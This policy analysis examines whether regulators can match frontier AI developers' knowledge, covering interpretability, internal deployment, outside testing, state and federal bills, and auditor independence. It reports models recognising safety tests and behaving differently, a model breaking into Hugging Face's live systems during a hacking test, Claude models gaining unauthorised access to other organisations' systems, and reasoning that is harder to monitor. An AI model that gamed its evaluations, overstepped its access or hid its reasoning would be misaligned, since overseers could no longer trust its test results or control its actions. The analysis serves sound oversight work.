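Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose ones, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each runs on a *model*, a set of billions of numbers called weights that turn a request into a reply or an action. Engineers write a program that adjusts the weights, using vast amounts of text and practice tasks, until the model performs well. An aircraft designer understands a wing partly because he drew it, but AI developers lack this source of understanding because they did not choose the weights that determine what the system will do.

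Premise 1, that the firm knows more than the regulator, still holds for frontier AI developers, which have a great deal of information that outsiders lack. But most of that information is in files, and little of it is the designer's knowledge that Downer thinks regulators can never match.

### Where the advantage comes from

The developer holds the weights, the training data and the models it has not released. An outsider can usually only send requests to a released model and read the answers. Someone with the weights can also examine the calculations inside the model as it runs, or alter them and see what changes. Someone with the training data can check whether it contains the questions used to test the model. A company could give an inspector all of this if the law required it.

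Developers also have more computing power and more people who know how to test a model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in February 2026 the company set out to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The method was meant to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders who look for jailbreaks in return for cash rewards. Anthropic declared the goal met in October, after comparing an automated system with the reward schemes it had run against its biological-weapons filters that year. The company set the target and judged its own result, so the claim deserves some caution. If the claim is right, the advantage probably came largely from automation and computing power, which an agency could buy.

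*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of an AI system inside the company, before or without public release. Like internal testing, it leaves records of what the system did, including what it did wrong. Anthropic chose to publish an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but outsiders cannot tell what any developer has withheld.

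Developers know surprisingly little about why their systems act as they do. Of the kinds of knowledge a developer could have, this would be the most like an aircraft designer's and the hardest for a regulator to obtain.

### How little developers understand

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that AI companies do not understand how their own systems work. When an AI system summarises a financial document, he wrote, its makers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why it picks one word over another. He quoted his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built", and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

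*Interpretability* research tries to find out what happens inside a model. Single artificial neurons are mostly hard to interpret because each helps to represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers found a way to identify combinations of neurons that each correspond to one concept, such as hedging or hesitating, and called them features. Anthropic identified more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so the catalogue covered perhaps 3% of them. The catalogue also did not show how a model combines features in sequence, though researchers had traced a few of these sequences by hand. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model first activates the feature for Texas and then the one for Austin. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of these sequences.

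He was nevertheless optimistic. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he said he would bet on a sophisticated diagnostic scan for AI within five to ten years.

Interpretability teams have since become less ambitious about complete understanding. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and other colleagues at Google DeepMind, announced that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could make measurable progress on. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda dismissed the search for near-complete understanding as basically useless so far. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed mainly to understand fully how models work, but now gave more weight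 to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey attributed this to urgent needs, such as finding out why models had attacked real computer systems, and did not call the older programme a failure. Neither team expects to be able to understand a model fully any time soon.

The chief project engineer of Boeing's 737 MAX did not fully understand its flight-control software but could have asked colleagues who did. An AI company may have nobody who understands its models that well. Its staff presumably have some tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which training changes tend to cause trouble, but that is much less than knowing why a model did what it did.

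### What access would and would not fix

Even with access to an aircraft's documents, the FAA's teams were far too small to absorb them all. An agency that held an AI model's weights could not read them either, but the developer has the same problem. Access to the weights would therefore bring a regulator closer to the developer's level of understanding than access to drawings ever brought the FAA to Boeing's.

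The regulator would still need computers, software tools and skilled people. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) recalled helping to set up the US government's AI safety team in 2023. He thought the team should have worked inside and alongside the leading companies, but it had "neither the funding nor the access" to do so. Taylor now runs an AI company and wants Congress to pay for such teams. Premise 2 holds that the regulator cannot catch up at acceptable cost. Taylor's account supports this only weakly, because it shows that nobody had yet paid the cost, and a legislature could have supplied both the funding and the access.

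### AI systems that never leave the company

An aircraft manufacturer earns nothing from an airliner it keeps in a hangar, so it eventually has to apply for a certificate, but an AI developer can use a system to write its own software for years without showing the system to any customer. In 2025 Amodei reported that AI was generating about 90% of his company's internal code, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026).

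The version used inside a company may be more dangerous than the one it sells. Internally, developers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. They may also let a system change experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems on the company's own machines, which a public chatbot cannot do. Testing the public product may therefore reveal little about the system that could do the most harm.

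A regulator usually establishes jurisdiction over an activity before demanding information about it. Kwon and Casper point out that this order does not work for AI systems that companies run internally. Jurisdiction may depend on how much computing power went into training a model, what the model can do and how the company uses it, and the regulator cannot demand those facts until it has jurisdiction. A federal bill introduced in 2025, for example, would let officials ask for code, training data and weights, but they would have to know whom to ask. New York's registration rule identifies large developers, though not the systems they run internally.

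Even when companies must report, regulators may get little they can check. California and New York require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying data. Internal systems also change constantly. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the system may have quite different abilities, but the company never had to report a change if it judged each one too small to matter. The FAA faced the same difficulty with Boeing's list of significant changes to the 737, though aircraft designs do not change daily.

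Their evidence is a close reading of laws and bills as they stood in January 2026, so it identifies ways a company could escape scrutiny but doesn't show that any company had. They also say that the information gap is "not inevitable", and examples from other industries support this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors on site at nuclear plants, and drug companies must send their trial plans to the FDA before testing a drug on people. Neither agency has to discover the activity first. An AI law could likewise require developers to declare any system that passes a fixed threshold, such as a total amount of computing power used to run it. This threshold would miss some dangerous systems and catch some harmless ones, but regulators would not have to discover a system before they could scrutinize it. A dishonest company could still fail to declare a system, and whistleblowers might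 then be the only way to find out.

### What outsiders have found

Outsiders have nevertheless learned a good deal about what AI systems can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, in some cases before release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites the institute's finding that models could complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with more than ten years' experience. Models also succeeded more than 60% of the time on test tasks involving self-replication, though the institute thought self-replication unlikely in the real world under current conditions. These figures predate the models of late 2026. The institute needed skilled testers to get these results, but not an understanding of why the models succeeded.

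Sometimes an outsider can check a result without that skill. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and its output included computer-checkable proofs. As Taylor notes, anyone can download these and verify them in minutes, including people who could never have found them. This is strong evidence against premise 3, that a valid test needs the firm's knowledge, when the test is whether a proof is correct. It doesn't show that the model is safe, because nobody knows how to write "this system will not attack anyone" as a theorem.

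Outsiders may even notice a problem first. In the summer of 2026, a system using OpenAI's models was taking a test of its hacking ability when it found a security loophole and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without knowing anything about the model responsible. OpenAI had better access to the test than anyone else, but realised only five days later that its test had caused the break-in.

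The evaluation group METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI gave outside testers deep access to the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents, and that the testers found gaps in it.

Interpretability tools have spread beyond the developers too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading out the concepts a model uses midway through its reasoning, and have released the code and a demonstration on a model whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can practise on such models, but they can use the method on a company's unreleased model only if the company or the law gives them access.

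### When a system recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests. Some AI systems have learned to recognise tests although nobody intended it, and this can mislead the developer as well as the regulator.

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions its developers did not intend, the model scored 0%. Nanda explained that the model was recognising the tests, and was much better at this than earlier models. Anthropic's researchers found a simple remedy. They recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass through it as it works, for one prompt indicating a test and for another indicating a conversation with a real user:

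difference = activations (test) − activations (real user).

When the researchers subtracted this difference while the model was running, the model seemed to stop treating the situation as a test, so they could rerun their tests.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a later method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. A description that omits something important leads to a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative ones. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers confirmed their findings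 by other means.

How much damage recognition does depends on how often it happens. Suppose that a model misbehaves in one ordinary task out of a hundred, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction r of tests, the chance that 1,000 of them reveal nothing is

(1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))¹⁰⁰⁰.

This chance is practically zero for a model that never recognises a test, about 14% for one that recognises 80% of tests, and 90% for one that recognises 99%. Rost cites research in which models told tests from ordinary use with up to 80% accuracy. This accuracy is not quite the same as the share of tests recognised, but it suggests that testers could still catch fairly common misbehaviour by running many tests. They would lose that option if models became much better at recognising tests.

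What a model writes may also become less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers check it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. A growing share of the evidence is therefore visible only to people with access to the model's internals.

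This gives premise 3 some support, since a tester who sees only a model's answers may miss what matters. But it shows that testers need access to the model, not that they need the developer's judgement. Both Claude examples come from Anthropic's staff, so they do not show that outsiders would have done as well. However, the explanation method also helped automated investigators find the fault in a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed even without seeing its training data. An outside team with the weights and similar tools might do the same.

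Neither developers nor outsiders can test a model before it exists. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for hidden and unintended aims, made testing current models its second priority because such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do" (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). Developers face the same limit when they decide what to build next.

### Effort and dangerous secrets

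A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, because the tester may have worded the request badly, given the model too few tools or stopped too early. If each attempt at a dangerous task has a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others, a tester who can make only ten attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing one succeed, while a developer that makes 1,000 has a chance of more than 99%. The two could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if both report their results honestly.

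There is good reason to use the developer's resources for testing, but less reason to let the developer choose the test or interpret the result, since a regulator could require 1,000 attempts and examine the records. Even a wealthy company can stop after ten attempts if it would rather not find a dangerous ability.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a copy of a helpful-only model would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments, and each additional person with access could leak it. A detailed account of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon might also be dangerous. Kwon and Casper add that companies have legitimate trade secrets, and that outside access requires secure facilities and staff with the right expertise. But they observe that other high-stakes industries protect confidential information while letting regulators verify it. The danger of leaks is a reason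 to limit the number of inspectors and vet them carefully, but a company's own employees can leak secrets too.

Taylor wants more of the tests themselves to be public. He rejects the objection that this would help people evade them, because the algorithms that protect federal computer systems are public and engineers trust them for that reason. The comparison is only partly convincing. Cryptographers design an algorithm to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key, but an AI test can lose its value once developers train their models on the questions, much as the official routine became useless once Volkswagen knew it. A regulator could publish its methods and keep the questions secret, and Taylor himself welcomes a classified government benchmark for hacking ability.

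### Can disclosure close the gap?

Oversight depends on independent evaluation, and Rost makes the more radical argument that people lose the ability to provide it as an AI system's abilities outgrow those of any human. Disclosure works when a company is merely keeping a secret. For example, American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. It predicted no better than untrained volunteers. Its maker kept the method secret, but any statistician could have assessed it if it had been disclosed. Rost argues that disclosure stops working when a system detects a test and changes its behaviour, because even full access to the weights and training records might not reveal what the system will do in ordinary use. He thinks disclosure also fails when a company writes its own safety rules, runs its own tests and interprets the results.

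The last of these problems, that a firm can write and mark its own safety tests, has little to do with capability. A toaster manufacturer could do the same, and the remedy would be an outside body with the power to object. Systems that detect tests are a more serious problem, but the Claude cases show that access to a model's internals can sometimes reveal the detection or suppress it. These cases are consistent with Rost's claim that full access may not be enough, and a simple subtraction may not work on a more capable model. But disclosure has already helped, so his conclusion that it does not solve the problem is too strong as a general rule.

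Rost's assumption about overseers is also too demanding. People can often check work they could not have done, as the mathematical proofs show, and a statistician can tell whether a drug saves lives without being able to invent one. Rost accepts that an inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who run them, but he argues that an AI system's abilities have no physical equivalent to count. That is a good objection to anyone who claims to have proved that a dangerous ability is absent, but many useful checks require much less than such proof.

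Rost also rated several existing arrangements on six dimensions, including legitimacy and accountability, and counted how many dimensions were strained or failing in each. The count was three for sentencing software, one for the FDA's oversight of AI medical devices, three for the European Union's AI Act, four for the UK institute and six for developers' voluntary commitments. This order runs from the least capable technology to the most, but the FDA had the lowest count even though it regulates more complex products than sentencing software. Rost concedes that without the voluntary commitments, the remaining cases would not support even a hypothesis that strain increases with capability. He did all the ratings himself and acknowledges that weak institutions could explain the pattern as well as powerful AI does.

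Even if Rost is right, his argument does not support delegation, because a system too capable for any human to evaluate would also be beyond a developer's employees. He also notes that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding how it works. As systems become harder to check, that power matters more, and premise 5, that the product must go ahead anyway, becomes harder to defend.

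### Leaving oversight to AI

If people cannot keep up with frontier AI, perhaps other AI systems can check it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) looks for guidance in administrative law, the rules that govern public agencies. Legislatures create agencies that know more than they do, and judges review agency decisions on subjects they may not understand. Legislatures and judges deal with this gap partly by limiting what an agency may decide and requiring it to explain itself. A court can check whether an agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, even if the judge could not have reached the decision alone.

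Caputo would treat AI systems similarly. An AI might research the level of risk at which a company should run a full safety evaluation, or decide where human testers should look first, but an accountable person might still make the final decision. People might reserve some questions entirely for themselves, such as the military use of autonomous AI. He calls the analysis preliminary, and it relies on analogy, without experiments.

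The analogy is weakest when it comes to the reasons for a decision. An agency's decision leaves memos and drafts, and people who disagreed with it can testify. An AI system can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with what determined its answer, and Lindsey's report suggests that newer models write down less of their reasoning. Caputo hopes that interpretability will eventually provide a better guarantee than courts get from human officials. The work on Claude Opus 4.6 gives some support to that hope, but a court could not decide many cases if it had to confirm every statement by independent methods.

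If a regulator used one company's model to examine another model from the same company, the two might share blind spots because they were trained in similar ways. Using a rival's model would reduce that risk, but the rival would have an interest in the result. Either way, the regulator would rely on a system that its own developer only partly understands.

AI can still do much of the testing if people choose tasks whose results they can check. When Anthropic's automated tester finds a jailbreak, anyone with access to the model can test whether it works. A report that the tester found nothing is much harder to confirm, but people can judge it by planting faults in other models and counting how many the tester finds. Anthropic has run such exercises with human teams and with AI investigators, and several of the human teams found the planted fault. A regulator could plant its own faults without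 telling the developer what they were. It would learn how often the tester misses problems that people can think of, though faults that arise on their own in training may be harder to find.

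## Who tests frontier AI: developers, governments and outside evaluators

A regulator needs skilled staff and access to a model to plant faults in it or to check anyone else's tests of it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued in May 2023 that governments should let the companies set the limits on AI, because "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible". He added that "there's no one in the government who could get it right", as Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?* reported. A month earlier, according to Fortune (2023), he had taken the more moderate view that there were "very few people in government who understand this stuff", and so preferred to let companies write voluntary guidelines.

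These remarks lead to different policies. A government with too few people who understand AI can hire more, including engineers from companies such as Google, who would bring their knowledge with them. Hiring would be pointless only if nobody outside the industry could understand the technology, which is implausible given how much outsiders have already found. Schmidt also worried that AI systems would become too complicated for people to comprehend fully, but then the companies' own testers wouldn't fully understand them either. Neither remark addresses premise 4, that the firm will use and report its knowledge faithfully.

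The argument was still current in Washington three years later. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a White House official told Axios the companies had the most expertise and were free to "throttle their models" if they thought the situation was dire. This arrangement was looser than delegation in aviation, where Congress gave the FAA the job of certifying aircraft and the FAA passed much of the work to manufacturers. No federal law gave any agency the job of approving frontier models, so developers tested them by default.

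### What the laws leave to developers

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, was the first American state law on frontier AI safety. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the law relies on developers to design their own risk management because they "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They choose the tests and decide which results would be too dangerous. When they release a model, they must disclose how far outside evaluators helped to assess it, but they don't have to involve any.

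The report defends requiring disclosure as a way to gather evidence. AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule may soon be useless, but waiting leaves the public exposed, so the state first makes companies disclose what they do and writes better rules later. This is a reasonable first step, but the companies decide which tests to run. A legislature that learns mainly from their disclosures will know little about the tests they did not think of or did not want to run.

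New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, closely follows California's model. Illinois went further on 6 July 2026 with the first state law to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

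*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that an auditor in Illinois checks whether a company has kept to its own standards. If a company promises to spend one afternoon testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, the auditor can confirm that it did so but isn't there to judge whether an afternoon was enough. Such audits are useful for catching broken promises, but they let the developer choose the question its tests address, and the Cochrane review of drug trials suggests that much of sponsors' bias enters through that choice.

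The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter must generally have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. They may skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and cannot find suitable evaluators. The second exception follows the expertise argument, because it makes a shortage of outside experts a reason for less outside testing.

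### What governments can do for themselves

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests AI models. The Commerce Secretary set it up, and a bill drafted in June 2026 would have established it in law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Under the bill, its director would have overseen evaluations of American and foreign systems (DLA Piper, 2026). CAISI and its predecessor have relied on voluntary agreements with developers. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the predecessor in 2024, which is very little for work that needs so much computing power.

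Britain's AI Security Institute has had more money and staff. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, although the government had set it up without legal power to make developers hand over a model. Under a bill now before Congress, a developer counts as "very large" only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. That averages $3.3 billion a year, nearly forty times the institute's budget. A tester needs enough money to run a serious test many times, but it does not need to match the developer's spending, just as the FDA does not need to match the drug industry's.

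The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of the three. Under the AI Act, from 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The office can therefore demand information that the British institute can only request. Testing a model still requires a skilled team, however, and the more than 125 people the office employed in 2025 covered all its work on AI, not just testing.

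These budgets show what governments had chosen to spend. They don't establish premise 2, which requires that adequate public testing would cost too much. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that signalled closer oversight of the most powerful models on national security grounds, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The White House's framework for AI companies was still voluntary in September, Curi reported.

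### The government suspends a model

By then the American government had shown that it could stop a model without such a framework. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. It took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

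The Commerce Department made the decision, citing national security. The concern was jailbreaks, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the order at the time. The public therefore could not judge how serious the weakness was or how good the evidence for it was.

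Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported the company's argument that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This defence is awkward because it could be true either if the standard was unreasonably strict or if no company could meet a reasonable one.

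The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). His statement alone does not show whether this work fixed a fault or led to an understanding between the two sides.

Premise 5, that the product must go ahead even if nobody independent can check it, did not hold for these two weeks. Officials withdrew a leading model on a Friday evening, and customers switched to Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models. But the order was badly matched to the danger, because an American can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner can. A rule based on nationality makes sense mainly because export law was the tool officials had available.

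Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). An agency can block a product without much expertise, but it needs expertise, its own or someone else's, to block the right products and explain why.

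### Paying private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way for governments to get technical expertise without employing the experts themselves. In a *regulatory market*, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private organisations to achieve them. Each developer must buy oversight from one of these organisations, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government monitors the private regulators and takes away the licence of any that fail.

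The scheme answers premise 2 quite well, because a private regulator can pay engineers what the industry pays and change its methods without waiting for a legislature. But developers may shop for the most lenient regulator, as some medical device makers could with Europe's notified bodies. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this, so it must be able to tell a lenient regulator from a good one.

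For common accidents it could simply count them. Catastrophes are much harder. Suppose that five developers use a careless private regulator and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The chance that the government sees none in ten years is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

A regulator ten times as good would have a 95% chance of a clean record over ten years, so a clean record would be weak evidence of which kind the government had licensed. The government would have to inspect the private regulator's methods, which would take some of the expertise it had hoped the regulator would supply.

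### The bill in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create something close to a regulatory market. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members. On 15 September OpenAI endorsed parts of it, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside review, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

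The bill has two levels of checking. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor every year to check that it follows its own framework. This resembles the Illinois law. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed *independent verification organisation* to judge whether the framework is good enough. The verifier would also cover models the company uses only internally.

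To meet the "good enough" standard, the developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of both. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Engineers can help estimate these risks, but weighing a small chance of mass death against faster medical research is not a technical matter. Under the bill, private verifiers would make that judgement using methods that an official has approved.

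Verifiers would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a report or ask for a softer draft before the government saw it. Boeing's designees, by contrast, had to try to settle technical questions within the company first. Each report would also have to describe any material limits on what the verifier was able to see.

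The developer must register before it develops or operates a frontier model, or pay $10,000 a day. Kwon and Casper pointed out that regulators cannot ask about systems they don't know exist. Registration would help with this problem, although companies would register themselves and not each model.

Before granting a licence, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to find that "every element" of the verifier's plan is adequate. This would be demanding for an office with only 180 days to write the licensing rules, though it could convene panels of experts. The government would revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This exception would give verifiers a reason to report problems, but it might also encourage them to list every conceivable problem so that they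 could later claim to have warned about whichever one occurred.

According to BillTrack50, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override state laws that impose new duties on developers in the same areas. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it had gone no further by early September. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

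### The Massachusetts provision

The Massachusetts Senate added AI rules to a $575 million economic development bill that it passed on 24 July (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). Leading developers would have to hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days, which no other state requires. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt AI development (Ryan, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, 2026).

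Under an amendment offered the day before, Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), a developer would publish a risk report at least every 180 days, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. The evaluators would assess each type of risk themselves, examine the developer's reasoning, and say where they disagree. They would have access to the company's most capable models, including unreleased ones, and would also assess how far those models can automate AI research.

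Anthropic supports the provision and OpenAI opposes it. Donnie Fowler, who handles state policy for OpenAI, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine. The comparison describes the difference fairly, but it doesn't settle which one the public needs. A check of brake lights and wipers would not have caught Volkswagen's diesel emissions cheating. OpenAI's objection to duplication is stronger, because a developer that answers to several states could spend a lot of time satisfying slightly different rules. In a letter to legislators, OpenAI warned of "fragmented oversight", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

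The provision may not survive. The House passed its version of the bill on 8 July without any rules for frontier AI, and as of 3 December negotiators from both chambers were still trying to agree on a final text (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Any bill that has not reached the governor by 5 January 2027 will expire. The House majority leader said in November that he did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 of its outstanding bills (Lisinski 2026, *Lower your expectations*).

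### What changed pollution auditors' reports in Gujarat

Under both bills, a developer would choose its own evaluator and normally pay for the work. An experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence of how this arrangement affects audits. The state required certain polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

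The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. For two years, they kept 240 plants, chosen at random, under the old system and put the other 233 under a new one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers did back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

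Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, so most of the auditors evidently knew what result was wanted. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, although the legal limits had not changed. Honest reports showed the regulator which plants polluted most, and the plants had reason to expect it to act.

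Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. They had the same training and instruments under both, so a lack of expertise cannot explain the false reports. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. A legislature that copied only one of these changes might get much less than the full effect.

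### Would it work for AI?

The table compares Gujarat's two systems with the two American bills.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | What discourages a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Little in practice |
| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central fund | Back-checks, later pay for accuracy |
| Massachusetts Senate amendment | The developer | The developer, unless the state arranges other funding | Publication, possible public ratings |
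| FRONTIER Act verifier | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Possible loss of licence |

The Massachusetts amendment forbids a developer from making payment depend on the result. But a developer could pay in full for a critical report and hire someone else for the next one, and every evaluator would know this. With three evaluations a year, the developer would soon be choosing an evaluator again. The amendment also bars evaluators from depending financially on the developer, which is hard to reconcile with letting the developer be a small evaluator's biggest customer.

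The amendment's drafters seem to have seen the problem. The state's attorney general would explore licensing evaluators and arrange public or pooled funding if the legislature provides money. A levy on developers, paid into a common fund, would come close to Gujarat's central payment without costing taxpayers much. The attorney general could also rate evaluators on their rigour and record of finding real problems. But feedback from developers could count towards the rating, and a developer is likely to think less of an evaluator that has just exposed problems in its technology.

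Back-checks would need to be more frequent for AI. A Gujarat auditor who falsified reports on ten plants, each with a 20% chance of a repeat measurement, would escape with probability

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

If each misleading report had a 20% chance of being caught, an AI verifier who wrote two in a year would have a 64% chance (0.8²) of escaping detection. The remedy is to repeat part of every evaluation. There are so few developers that this would be affordable, but someone would need the staff to do it.

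Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger of an AI system. If an auditor records half the particles that a second engineer finds in the same chimney, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied. Two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model would help a terrorist because they asked it different questions or gave it different tools. Building AI evaluations that measure what they are meant to remains "notoriously difficult", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). An evaluator who wants to please a client can therefore bias the results more easily than an auditor in Gujarat could, and a regulator would find it harder to prove. This makes independence more important for AI evaluators and harder to enforce.

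A second team can still rerun the same test on the same model, count how many attempts the first team made, and see whether the report left out a bad result. These checks would miss a flaw in a test that both teams used, but they would catch the cruder ways of pleasing a client, which were enough to corrupt most of the audits in Gujarat.

### Who may look and who may publish

An honest evaluator can still miss a fault because the developer controls what the evaluator sees. Both bills let a developer require outsiders to work on its premises, and the Massachusetts amendment allows limits on note-taking. These restrictions can be sensible for security, but they make it harder for an evaluator to review the evidence later.

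The amendment gives the evaluator the right to publish its own report within 30 days of delivering it. Redactions may protect trade secrets and public safety, among other things, and the next evaluator must assess whether the redactions in the developer's own risk report were appropriate. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would publish the yearly audit report, with redactions that it has made and justified. Unlike the June directive, the amendment gives evaluators some protection against clients who would rather suppress the results, and it lets other experts find mistakes in the evaluators' work.

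Outside evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. A developer might dismiss a safety researcher for breaking its rules on sensitive information, while she says she was only answering an evaluator's questions, as her job required.

Nobody outside the company could tell which account was right without seeing the company's evidence. A company must be able to punish someone who leaks secrets, but it could use the same policy to keep information from an evaluator. Whichever account was right, the dismissal would do harm if it made her colleagues think it safer to tell an evaluator as little as possible. Boeing's designees faced a milder form of this pressure when company procedures discouraged them from talking to the FAA.

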